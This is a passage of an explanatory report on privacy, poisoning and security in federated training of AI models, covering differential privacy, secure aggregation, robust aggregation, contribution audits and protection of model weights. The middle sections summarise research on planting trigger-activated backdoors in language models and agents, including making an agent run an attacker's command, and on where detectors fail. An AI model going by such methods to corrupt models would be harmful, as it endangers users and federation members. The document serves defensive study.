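2. If a gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to every number in the total, with a standard deviation of σ × C.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the total, and the added noise hides a change of that size. An accounting program calculates ε, the limit on privacy loss, for the whole run. If a site clips and adds noise before sending anything, this limit holds against the aggregator, the other sites and anyone who later gets the model.

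The protection applies only to the chosen unit. With ε = 1 per record, removing two records can change a probability by a factor of up to e². For a site with 1,000 records, the limit is e^1000, or about 2 × 10^434. That is too large to be a useful restriction, so a per-record guarantee does not ensure that the site's participation stays hidden.

A federation could instead protect whole sites by clipping each site's update to length C and adding noise to the sum, but it has too few sites to average out much of the noise. With n sites and σ = 1 (noise of standard deviation C on each weight), the noise in the average has a length of about C × √(number of weights) / n, while the average of the clipped updates is at most C long.

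| What the protection covers | Weights | Contributions averaged | Length of noise, as a multiple of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short text | 1 billion | 518,000 texts | 0.06 |
| A phone | 5 million | 10,000 phones | 0.2 |
| A site, which sends a small adapter | 1.4 million | 3 sites | 390 |
| A site, which sends a full model | 7 billion | 3 sites | 28,000 |

These ratios exaggerate the damage, because some of the noise falls in directions that barely affect the model. They still explain why protection for each participant is realistic for phone keyboards but very hard for three laboratories.

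### What privacy costs in quality

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy, at ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
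| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 probably comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, since VaultGemma used the previous generation's data and methods. In return for the lower performance, the researchers detected no memorisation when they prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training texts, whereas every other Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

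The guarantee is still weaker for repeated text, because the data mixture could include the same document up to seven times and each copy counts as a separate unit. For a text that appeared in seven sequences, ε = 2 becomes 14, which allows the text's presence to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 1.2 million.

Training also required a lot of computation. Large batches dilute the noise, so each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences. The full run processed 53 trillion tokens and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, two-thirds of the computation used to train Covenant-72B, a model 72 times larger. Few institutions could do the same. Sandia's first set of internal text would fill less than a third of one such batch.

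To choose these settings, the team extended the method of *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). They trained small models with different sizes, numbers of steps and ratios of noise to batch size, then fitted curves that predicted the final model's loss to within 1%. Before reserving any machines, a federation could use the same approach to estimate how much a given ε would raise the loss.

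Fine-tuning should lose less quality than training from scratch, because a public model has already learned the language without noise. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, which is usually what a federation wants to protect. Kotevska and colleagues give no figures for the loss of quality in federated fine-tuning, and they urge researchers to state their privacy budgets (the values of ε) plainly. The closest evidence is a test by Kalikman and colleagues, in which Gemma 3 4B learned a set of facts almost as well with noise of up to 0.01 per gradient value as without it, but did no better than guessing with noise of 1. The test did not clip the gradients, so these noise levels don't correspond to any ε.

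### Secure aggregation

In secure aggregation, the sites disguise their updates with random numbers before sending them. Suppose sites A, B and C want to add the changes 5, 3 and 8 to one weight. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number: 20 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. One site in each pair adds the number to its change, and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Site | True change | Masks | Sent to the aggregator |
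|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20 +7 | 32 |
| B | 3 | −20 +11 | −6 |
| C | 8 | −7 −11 | −10 |
| Total | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The masks cancel, so the aggregator learns the total but not the three individual changes. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value looks completely random. They also need a way to rebuild the masks of a site that drops out, because otherwise the total is useless.

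If A and B collude, they can subtract their own updates from the total without breaking the masks and get 16 − 5 − 3 = 8, which is C's exact update. A site is protected only if at least one other honest site takes part in the same sum, and even then the attackers learn the sum of the honest updates. With only two sites, each can work out the other's update, but the aggregator still cannot see the separate updates.

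Secure aggregation still exposes the sum of the sites' updates, so inversion and extraction attacks remain possible. It can, however, reduce the noise needed for differential privacy. Each site adds a share of the noise, and the shares combine in the sum, so the federation needs only as much noise as one data centre holding all the records would. The sites must allow for collusion, since colluding members can subtract their own shares of the noise.

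Li and colleagues, who develop the APPFL framework at Argonne, list secure aggregation and differential privacy among the features that a production framework needs, but they do not measure either. Secure aggregation would make uploads larger. The total of three 16-bit numbers can need 18 bits, so every masked number must have 18, and each site's upload for a 70-billion-parameter model would grow from 140 GB to about 158 GB. Uploads of 4-bit updates would grow by 50%, from 4 bits per number to 6. Each site must also generate two masks as large as its update, which would take about a minute at 5 GB of random numbers per second. These overheads look acceptable for rounds of 40 minutes, but recovering from dropouts could add more.

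A hardware-isolated aggregator is an alternative way to hide individual updates. Either way, hiding the updates makes it harder to check them for sabotage.

### Secrets that belong to an institution

Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the most damaging disclosure may be about an institution rather than any single record. A hospital may want to hide whether it contributed in a given month, because this could reveal that it has a particular group of patients. A university may want to hide its research strategy, such as which materials it plans to test next, and a company or laboratory may want to hide a capability, such as the precision of an instrument.

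Ordinary operating records can reveal these secrets. A scheduler log shows when a laboratory submitted a job, how many nodes it requested and how urgently. FedQueue's aggregator needs each site's queue wait in every round. Even a site without access to the logs can time each round.

In a federated fine-tuning test on an exascale supercomputer, communication time per round rose from about 33 seconds to 275 as the number of clients grew to 96. Each client sent the same amount of data, so the extra time came from clients waiting for one another. Round time therefore depends on who takes part, and anyone able to time the rounds could see the effect. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues note that nobody used these times to identify a participant. All the clients also ran on one system. Between distant institutions, ordinary variation in queues and networks could hide much of the signal.

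They also define what hiding participation would mean. For an observer who sees v:

Pr[v | site took part] ≤ e^ε × Pr[v | site did not take part]

This condition resembles differential privacy, but v includes the released weights, the round times and the coordination messages together. The inequality must also hold under every plausible assumption about how a site's data and its job schedule are related. Choosing those assumptions is an unsolved problem, and none of the controls in the example meets the bound.

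Some partial defences are simple. Rounds on a fixed timetable reveal less than rounds that end when the last site reports. With secure aggregation, a site that sits out a round could send a masked zero, so its traffic would look like a contributor's. But the combined update would then be smaller than usual, which would hint that a site had sat out.

### Six questions for a privacy claim

Statements such as "the data stay private" are too vague to check. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues propose that every claim name six things: the asset it protects, the observer it protects against, the channel through which that observer might learn something, the disclosure the partners permit, the guarantee, and the evidence for it.

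The paper's example is a consortium of a national laboratory, a university, a hospital and a company that train a model together. The table summarizes four of the paper's claims.

| | Hospital records | Hospital's update | Company's formulations | Hospital's participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Operator and other users of the computing facility | Honest-but-curious aggregator | Public users of the model | Public users who collude with another member |
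| Channel | Shared storage | Updates | Model answers and adapter weights | Released weights and round times |
| Permitted disclosure | None | The average only | General trends | That the hospital is a member, but not its role in each round |
| Guarantee | Access control, encryption, hardware isolation | Secure aggregation | Rules on where information may flow, and attack tests before release | None in place |
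| Evidence | Access logs and attestation | Proof of the protocol | Release certificate and test report | None |

Each of the first three controls works and would pass review on its own, but together they can still reveal that the hospital took part. Suppose a federation has eight hospitals and its new model suddenly handles a rare childhood disease well. That points to the two children's hospitals among the members. If the round times suggest that one of them was offline that month, the data probably came from the other. An attacker could infer this by combining the public list of members, the released model and the timing.

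To protect information about participation, a consortium can list it as a separate asset and check what each observer can see across all channels. The number of combinations to check grows quickly, but most observers fall into a few roles, such as operator, fellow member, auditor or public user, so a small consortium can review one role at a time.

The form's designers acknowledge its limits. Filling it in does not protect any data, and it will omit any channel that nobody thought of. The consortium is an invented example, so the evidence that the form finds more gaps than existing methods comes from the designers' own comparison with two of them. It would still be a useful exercise for a real federation and would take little effort. The weapons laboratories, for instance, could state whether their review of released weights covers only classified text or also what can be inferred from the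 weights about each laboratory's work.

### What nobody has audited

Kotevska and colleagues report that researchers have yet to measure how much private data leaks through shared weights under realistic multi-site conditions at the scale of the supercomputer and weapons-laboratory runs. Tracing a leak to the member responsible is also unproven at that scale. The inversion experiments above used small models, short texts or few records, and no attack tests were published for the large runs.

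Kotevska, Jha and colleagues propose three tests of whether an attacker can tell that an institution took part in training. In the first, researchers retrain the model without one institution and see whether an attacker can tell the two versions apart. In the second, the attacker sees only the round times. In the third, the attacker combines the weights, the public membership list and the timing. Leaving out each of the three weapons laboratories in turn would take at least three more training runs. One run of the 8-billion-parameter model takes 28 hours, so the first test is feasible for small models but probably not for the largest.

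A less demanding check is to plant invented records, such as a fictional patient with a made-up birthday, in each site's data before training. The federation can then try to extract them from the site's update, the shared model and the version to be released. This audit can only disprove a privacy claim, because a better attack may succeed where this one failed. If an attack recovers a planted record, the sites can retrain with stronger protection before releasing the weights.

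## Poisoned contributions, false work and untrusted code

Privacy protections are designed for federations in which every site wants to train a good model. A dishonest site may corrupt the shared model or claim credit for training it never did. The federation can also harm its members, because each site runs others' software next to its most sensitive data.

### Bad data and bad updates

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training. An attacker can plant harmful examples in the data a site trains on, or alter the weights the site sends out. A site with bad data may be honest and would then want to clean its data if it knew about the problem, whereas a site that alters the weights it sends out will try to hide it. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes malicious users who get harmful examples into honest sites' training data through ordinary data collection, for example when a company trains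 on its customers' conversations.

Some attacks make the model worse at everything. The loss on test data rises, so the federation can notice and return to an earlier checkpoint. An honest mistake, such as recording blood glucose in the wrong unit, can have the same effect. A backdoor is harder to find. It changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a code word, so ordinary tests miss it.

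### How many poisoned documents are enough?

The best-known study of poisoned training data is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work reliably at any size.

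For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to poison. In fine-tuning, a given number of poisoned examples also worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

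Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned to plant a backdoor that would make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They then used clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor survived this training and was stronger in larger models. With a trigger that could occur naturally in users' requests, the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 13% of test prompts at the smallest size and 93% at the largest. General capability tests did not reveal the backdoor, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

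However, 0.1% of that text is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with a rare trigger that an attacker would have to plant in the agent's input. With 2,500 documents, ten times the earlier number, the attack's success rate fell from 20% to 1.4% in a single run. Making an agent take a harmful action therefore seems to require far more poisoned text than making a model produce gibberish, at least with that trigger. The natural trigger worked much better at 0.1%, but they did not test it at lower rates.

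In a federation, the poison could be in one site's data. The 420,000 tokens would make up less than 0.3% of Sandia's first set of internal text. Anthropic calls poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. A federation loses much of this advantage, because each site has to screen its own records and the other members can examine only the updates and the shared model. If the model will act as an agent, its users can also check commands before they run, which helps however the poison got in.

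### Backdoors in jointly trained models

Attackers inside a federation can plant backdoors too. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten sites, up to four of them malicious, fine-tune adapters for 7-billion-parameter models over 20 rounds. In one test, the attackers taught the model to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Under plain averaging, Llama 2 refused 40% to 91% of these requests, depending on which of five attacks the attackers used. FLAME and FreqFed, two older defences that filter out suspicious updates, lowered these figures by less than three percentage points.

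In another test, the attacks were meant to make the model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. After one attack, Llama 2 complied with 48% of the requests with the trigger and 44% without it. The attack had mostly weakened the model's safety training in general, so an ordinary safety test would have revealed the damage.

A backdoor can also spread without a central server. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 sites, one of them malicious, that exchanged adapters with their neighbours. Honest sites absorbed the backdoor and passed it on. The worst-affected honest site eventually refused 78% of triggered requests, compared with 5% without an attacker. Its behaviour looked almost normal for the first twelve rounds, so a short pilot would have missed the problem.

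Attackers may be able to plant a backdoor without touching the training data. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four participants each held a quarter of the layers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The attacker held a middle quarter and saw neither the prompts nor the answers as text. With the trigger present, the share of safe replies to harmful requests fell from 80% to 6%, while the loss on ordinary data barely changed. The backdoor still worked on about 60% of these requests after further safety training. The experiment covered one small model and an attacker who knew which layers it held, but the result is a warning for projects such as Pluralis-8B, in which each participant also holds one stage of the model.

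### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Plain averaging lets one site move the shared model as far as it likes. Suppose four sites propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 to the same weight. The mean is 25.75, which is nowhere near what three of them want. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that a minority of sites cannot move far:

- The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when their number is even. Here it is 1.05.
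- The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 1.0 and 1.1, so the result is again 1.05.
- Krum compares whole updates instead of one weight at a time. It scores each update by its squared distance to its nearest neighbours, and adopts the single update with the lowest score.

With n sites and at most f attackers, Krum scores each update against its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which is one neighbour in the example. Each of the three similar updates scores 0.01 and the outlier scores about 9,781, so Krum would adopt one of the three. Its mathematical guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 sites, or five to withstand one attacker.

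Robust aggregation rules discard work from honest participants. Krum keeps only one update, and if three laboratories use the median, each weight in the new model comes from only one of them, although all three did the training. However, the server can compute the median and the trimmed mean one layer at a time, as it does for ordinary averaging.

These rules also do little against a careful attacker. If the fourth site sends 1.2 instead of 100, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all 1.05, while the three honest sites average 1.0. A small push in the same direction every round may be enough to plant a backdoor, which only has to affect rare inputs.

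### When an honest specialist looks like an attacker

The main objection to robust aggregation is that real institutions hold different data. The fourth site in the example may be sabotaging the model, or it may be a children's hospital teaching the model something the other three have never seen. Its update looks the same either way, and the median ignores it. A federation formed to combine different kinds of knowledge would then discard the contributions it most needs.

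Biswas and colleagues measured this problem on sites with different data, using a modified version of AlignIns, a detector that flags adapters whose direction or pattern of signs differs from the rest. It rejected more than a third of the adapters from honest sites and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

Their own method, CHORUS, tests how an adapter behaves instead of how much it differs. A site that receives an adapter shows it an example of a refusal and counts how often it copies the example, which a backdoored adapter does far more readily than a clean one. Sites that received the same adapter share their scores and decide by majority. The sites also look for refusal phrases that the adapter has memorised. With both tests, CHORUS caught every poisoned adapter and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. Average attack success among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at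 most 2.2%.

That is the most convincing reply to the objection so far, but it has been shown to work only on backdoors that cause refusals. A backdoor that makes a model give subtly wrong medical advice would need a different test. The method also assumes that most of each site's neighbours are honest, and every site must use GPU time to run the adapters it receives.

Chen and colleagues look for the opposite warning sign, updates that are too similar. In their experiments, the updates of honest sites were scattered, while attackers with a common goal sent similar ones. FedGraph links sites whose updates point in nearly the same direction and ignores any site with an unusual position in the resulting network. It classified 95.5% of sites correctly and wrongly flagged 2.33% of honest ones. The paper's claim that attack success consistently fell below 10% is too strong, since two of the five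 refusal attacks on Llama 2 still succeeded 15% and 18% of the time. The method might miss a lone attacker, because no other site would be sending similar updates, and it might wrongly flag two children's hospitals with similar patients.

A federation can also clip the updates, which limits each site's influence, and so the harm a saboteur can do, without excluding the specialist. With a limit of 2, the four updates average 1.25. A site with very different data could instead train a separate expert, as in FlexOlmo, and the host can test that expert alone and delete it if necessary.

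Institutions that know one another can simply ask about an unusual update. A hospital, for example, can explain why its update differs, and the other members can check whether the update improves results on the hospital's own test records without worsening results on theirs. Open runs with anonymous participants lack these safeguards.

### Checking updates that the aggregator cannot see

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the aggregator, but the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FedGraph all require them. With the four updates above, the aggregator would learn only their sum, 103. It could tell that something was wrong but not which site to exclude, and a careful backdoor would leave the sum looking normal.

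As a compromise, each site could attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is no larger than an agreed limit. This would stop the update of 100 without revealing the others, but it would not stop a backdoor of ordinary size. The malicious sites in Chen and colleagues' experiments enlarged their updates by only 20%. The computation needed for the proof grows with the number of weights. Chen and colleagues' adapters had about 17 million, while a full 7-billion-parameter model has roughly 400 times as many, so proofs are much more realistic for adapters.

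Alternatively, the sites can form groups, with secure aggregation inside each group and a robust rule across the group totals. Suppose 12 sites form four groups of three and the aggregator takes the median of the four totals. Each site's update is then hidden in a total of three updates instead of 12. Rejecting a group with one attacker also discards the work of its two honest members. Two attackers in different groups can corrupt half the totals, which is enough to sway the median. If the aggregator could see all 12 updates, it would take six attackers. Three laboratories are too few to form useful groups.

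An aggregator in isolated hardware could decrypt the updates, run any of these tests and release only the combined model. The sites would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, despite known weaknesses in such hardware. Behavioural tests like those in CHORUS would also require accelerators inside the isolated region to run the model once for each update. For a handful of institutions, this is still probably the best compromise, because only this approach lets them use every available defence without showing their updates to the operator.

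### Claims of work that nobody did

Open networks often pay contributors, which gives them a reason to cheat. A participant could train for five minutes instead of 20, or copy another participant's update and submit it as its own. Kryś and colleagues describe networks that let newcomers contribute without approval and rely on cryptographic proofs and checks by other participants. Proving every step of a large training run would take far too much computation, so most of the checking has to use less demanding methods.

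To score an update, a validator adds it to the shared model and measures how much the loss falls on text that the contributor did not choose. Bittensor, the network that rewarded the contributors to Covenant-72B, pays according to validators' scores. Scoring takes fairly little compute, because predicting text takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it, and a validator can use much less text than the contributor did.

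When updates are scored by their loss on test text, a copied update scores as well as the original. A specialist's update may score badly because the test text does not cover its subject, and a backdoor can score well because it hardly changes the loss.

The organiser can check the work itself by recomputing some of a contributor's training steps and comparing the results. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, simulated 100 participants who took turns training a small image-recognition model. Half were malicious and tried to plant a backdoor. The organiser audited 10% of the steps, and each time it caught a participant, it cut that participant's selection weight for later turns by a fifth. Attack success fell from 99.5% to 7.2%, and the run took 2.76% longer. Without audits, the honest participants' training did not remove the backdoor.

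The researchers assumed a checker that catches 90% of the false steps it examines. It does not examine every step, so a cheat has only a 9% chance of being caught at each one. A participant that cheated on 100 turns could expect the organiser to catch it about nine times, and the accumulated penalties would leave it with 13% of its original weight.

The low cost depends on the assumption that checking a step takes 30% as long as performing it. If the organiser had to repeat the work in full, auditing a tenth of the contributions would add about a tenth to the computation. An organiser of a real run would also face three problems that the simulation left out:

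- As with inference, results vary slightly between chips, and a careful cheat can hide within the differences that the checker has to tolerate.
- The simulated attackers did not know when training would end. If they had, they could have waited and poisoned the last few steps. The open runs of 2026 published their progress.
- The organiser needs the data that the participant trained on. That is easy with public text and impossible with a hospital's records.

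A penalty is also useless if a participant can return under a new name. Staking addresses this by requiring a deposit, which the participant loses if the network catches it cheating. With a 9% chance of discovery, a cheat that gains g per round gets away with it 91% of the time and loses its stake S the other 9%. Cheating stops paying when:

0.09 × S > 0.91 × g

The deposit therefore has to be about ten times the gain from one round of cheating. This deters people who want money, but a saboteur who wants a backdoor in a widely used model may be willing to lose the deposit.

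Among institutions, the more likely problem is a member that joins to receive the model and contributes almost nothing. Its partners cannot check its work by repeating the training, because they do not have its data. They can measure whether the model gets worse without its updates, but this penalises sites with ordinary data as well as idle ones. Attested hardware could confirm that the agreed training program ran for the agreed time, but not that the records it read were genuine.

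### Running somebody else's code

Training code needs to read a site's private records and then send out an update. Malicious or careless code could copy records into that update, read unrelated files, or use the site's network access to attack other systems. Kotevska and colleagues ask how a site can know what runs on its machines and decide what to trust.

If every site reviews the code itself, the sites duplicate one another's work, and a small hospital will probably review it less thoroughly than a national laboratory. If one central body reviews it for everyone, the sites have to wait for that body, and a single mistake exposes them all. Kotevska and colleagues favour a third arrangement, in which each site chooses whose reviews to accept:

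1. The publisher packages the application and signs it with a private key. The signature stops matching if anyone changes a single byte.
2. Independent reviewers examine that exact version and add their own signatures.
3. A hub distributes the application with all its signatures.
4. Each site's software checks the signatures against the site's own policy before running anything.

A hospital's policy might require signatures from its own security office and one outside laboratory, while a university might accept any two reviewers from a list. The table compares the arrangements for one new version of an application that ten sites want to run.

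| Who reviews | Reviews needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each site for itself | 10 | Duplicated work of uneven quality |
| One central reviewer | 1 | A bottleneck whose mistakes affect every site |
| Reviewers that each site chooses | Perhaps 3, shared among the sites | Most sites may end up relying on the same popular reviewer |

The argument for the third arrangement is plausible but rests on reasoning about incentives, not measurements. The design comes from a talk about Flower, the federated software, and two of the paper's authors work for the company that develops it. Kotevska and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has no shared standards for application formats, signatures or trust policies. Without them, a review done for one framework may be useless in another.

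Signatures prove who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the reviewers were competent. An approved application can still do harm if it downloads further code while running, or if the server sends it dangerous settings. Model files need the same care as programs, because some common formats can run code when a computer opens them. A site should accept only formats that store nothing but numbers and labels.

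Sites can also limit what running code can do. Flower's *Enterprise-Grade Federated AI* describes a design in which sites open every connection themselves, as the weapons laboratories do, and fetch their tasks from the server. The training code runs in a separate process from the software that manages the connection, and logs record each run. Attested hardware was only in preview, and the server still decides what each task contains.

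Training code can read the data it trains on even when it runs in isolation. A site can block all outgoing traffic except the model update and check that the update has the expected size, but malicious code could still hide many patient records in a full update. The site therefore still depends on somebody having read the code.

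## Protecting model weights held at many sites

Code review protects a site from the rest of the federation, but a weakness at one site can also endanger the federation. Each site usually holds a copy of the model, and anyone who steals a copy can run it without restrictions and without paying to train it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, compares the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 with an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens to run such a model.

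How much protection the weights need depends on what training added. Many federations start from an open model such as Llama, whose weights are already public. Someone who steals the trained weights then gains only what the members' training added, which may include private text that the thief can extract. If members pretrain a powerful new model together, its capabilities need protection too.

### Every round makes more copies

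Suppose five sites train a 70-billion-parameter model. During a round, each site may hold the global model it received, the version it has trained and a saved checkpoint. The aggregator holds the global model and the five returned versions. That makes 21 copies of about 140 GB each, not counting backups or files that the transfer software leaves behind. Each would fit on a portable drive, and a copy from the second-to-last round is probably almost as good as the final model.

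RAND warns that thieves can get around an organisation's main defences by stealing additional, less secure copies of the weights, and it recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) argues that research know-how is harder to contain than weights, because weights can be kept in one place. Ordinary federated training gives up that advantage by copying the weights to every site.

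If each of the five sites has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

| Situation | Yearly chance that at least one site is compromised |
|---|---|
| One site at 2% | 2% |
| Five sites at 2% | 9.6% |
| Four sites at 2% and one at 10% | 17% |
| Four sites at 1% and one at 10% | 13.5% |
| Four sites with no risk and one at 10% | 10% |

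In the last three rows, the weak site limits how much the others can reduce the total risk. Halving the risk at all four better sites helps less than bringing the weak site up to their standard, which would reduce the total to 9.6%. An attacker who wants this model will also look for the easiest way in, so the weakest site determines how well the model is protected.

Risks at different sites are not independent. If the only danger were a flaw in software that all five sites use, they would all be breached together, and the combined risk would be 2% rather than 9.6%. But sites also have local weaknesses, and an intruder at one may be able to reach others through its connections or a shared login. The aggregator is another target. Joining may also raise a site's risk, since a small hospital that nobody had reason to attack becomes a more attractive target once it holds a valuable model.

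### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins. It then set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
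| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND offers the measures as a guide, not a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

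A federation's security level is that of the least secure site holding the full weights. Security also depends on which countries the sites are in. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly, and warns that protection is much harder where local intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. An international federation faces this risk in every country where it keeps a copy.

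### What level have developers reached?

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Public statements since then do not suggest that leading developers have reached it.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a set of protections called ASL-3 with its model Claude Opus 4. It described them as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers, whereas its previous standard covered opportunistic theft. Anthropic acknowledged that the first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. That month, it also amended its policy so that ASL-3 security does not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. ASL-3 as then defined therefore roughly matches SL3 for outside criminals but covers fewer insiders.

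Anthropic later raised its security aims. Its 2026 policy requires protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the commentator thezvi. These are goals, and the company's roadmap calls for rapid and dramatic improvement in its defences against theft.

The most detailed plan for SL5 is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) developed with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They doubt private companies can vet their staff well enough to stop such an attacker, and suggest governments may need to help through classified contracts, shared information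 or new legal powers.

Governments mostly publish requirements for protecting information, not ratings for model weights. RAND links SL3 to the US standard for sensitive unclassified information (NIST SP 800-171), SL4 to the strictest general standard for federal cloud services (FedRAMP High), and SL5 to the protection of top-secret compartmented intelligence. The nuclear weapons agency's new cloud is authorised for Secret/Restricted Data, but that alone does not place it on RAND's scale.

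### What a shared research facility can meet

A well-run supercomputer centre can probably meet SL2 for weights. It already has guarded machine rooms, logs and central storage, and it can encrypt the model files and track the copies. SL3 conflicts with the way these centres work because it calls for dedicated devices and for software that lets people use the weights without access to the file. At these centres, a researcher who has permission to train a model can normally read its weights as an ordinary file and copy them.

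The number of people with access is another obstacle. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have it. Five laboratories with ten project members each already exceed that number, not counting system administrators and the suppliers who maintain the machines.

Kotevska, Jha and colleagues note that one research machine may serve projects under many different agreements. They also cite demonstrations that users of the same multi-GPU machine can learn about one another's activity through side effects such as timing. A centre could reduce these risks by reserving nodes and storage for the federation, with separate keys and a service that loads the weights for each job. This might reach SL3, but other users would lose access to those nodes and storage. SL4 would also require banning personal devices near the equipment and limiting how much data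 can leave, which is a poor fit for a facility built to send scientists their results.

### Confidential computing, step by step

A site can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing protects them during this last stage. It runs the work inside the isolated hardware region of a trusted execution environment. With current GPUs, the process works roughly as follows:

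1. The main processor creates an isolated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and encrypts its memory, so the operator's own software cannot read it.
2. The GPU blocks the rest of the computer from reading its memory and opens an encrypted channel to the virtual machine.
3. GPUs that share a job encrypt the data they send to one another, if the hardware and software support it.
4. The chips produce fingerprints of the software and settings they have loaded, and sign them with keys that can be traced to the manufacturer. This signed evidence is called attestation.
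5. A key server, run by the owner of the weights, checks the signatures, compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions and confirms that the evidence is fresh.
6. If everything matches, the server sends a decryption key that only this virtual machine can open.
7. The weights are readable only inside the protected region, and the program encrypts the trained update before sending it out.

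If a site changes one byte of the approved program, the fingerprint changes and the key server withholds the key. The server can also use a new key for each round, so a site that leaves cannot decrypt later versions. A hospital can use the same evidence to check the federation's program before loading patient records.

Kotevska, Jha and colleagues stress that attestation shows which code ran, not whether that code enforced the right rules on disclosure. An approved program that saves an unencrypted checkpoint would pass every check and still leak the weights. The isolated region also cannot control what the finished model later reveals in its answers.

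Thiergart and colleagues also found gaps in the hardware. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checking depend on the main processor's protected region, so a failure there can expose the GPU. They warn that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to extract data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the need to trust the main processor, but it is not a commercial product.

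Some sites cannot use confidential computing. Nvidia first offered it for GPUs with the H100, the generation after the A100s in Polaris and Perlmutter. Li and colleagues expect it may not be feasible on every node of a federation that mixes clouds and supercomputers. They suggest adding a layer of isolation with secure containers, which run the training inside a lightweight virtual environment. But without protected hardware, a container does little to protect the weights from the machine's owner.

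### Where the overhead grows

Inference on one GPU loses little speed in confidential-computing mode. Phala Network, which sells confidential-computing services, tested Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests and almost none for large models and long texts. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in this mode. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data that moves between the GPU and the main processor, and it is small because prompts and answers contain little data compared with the calculations they require.

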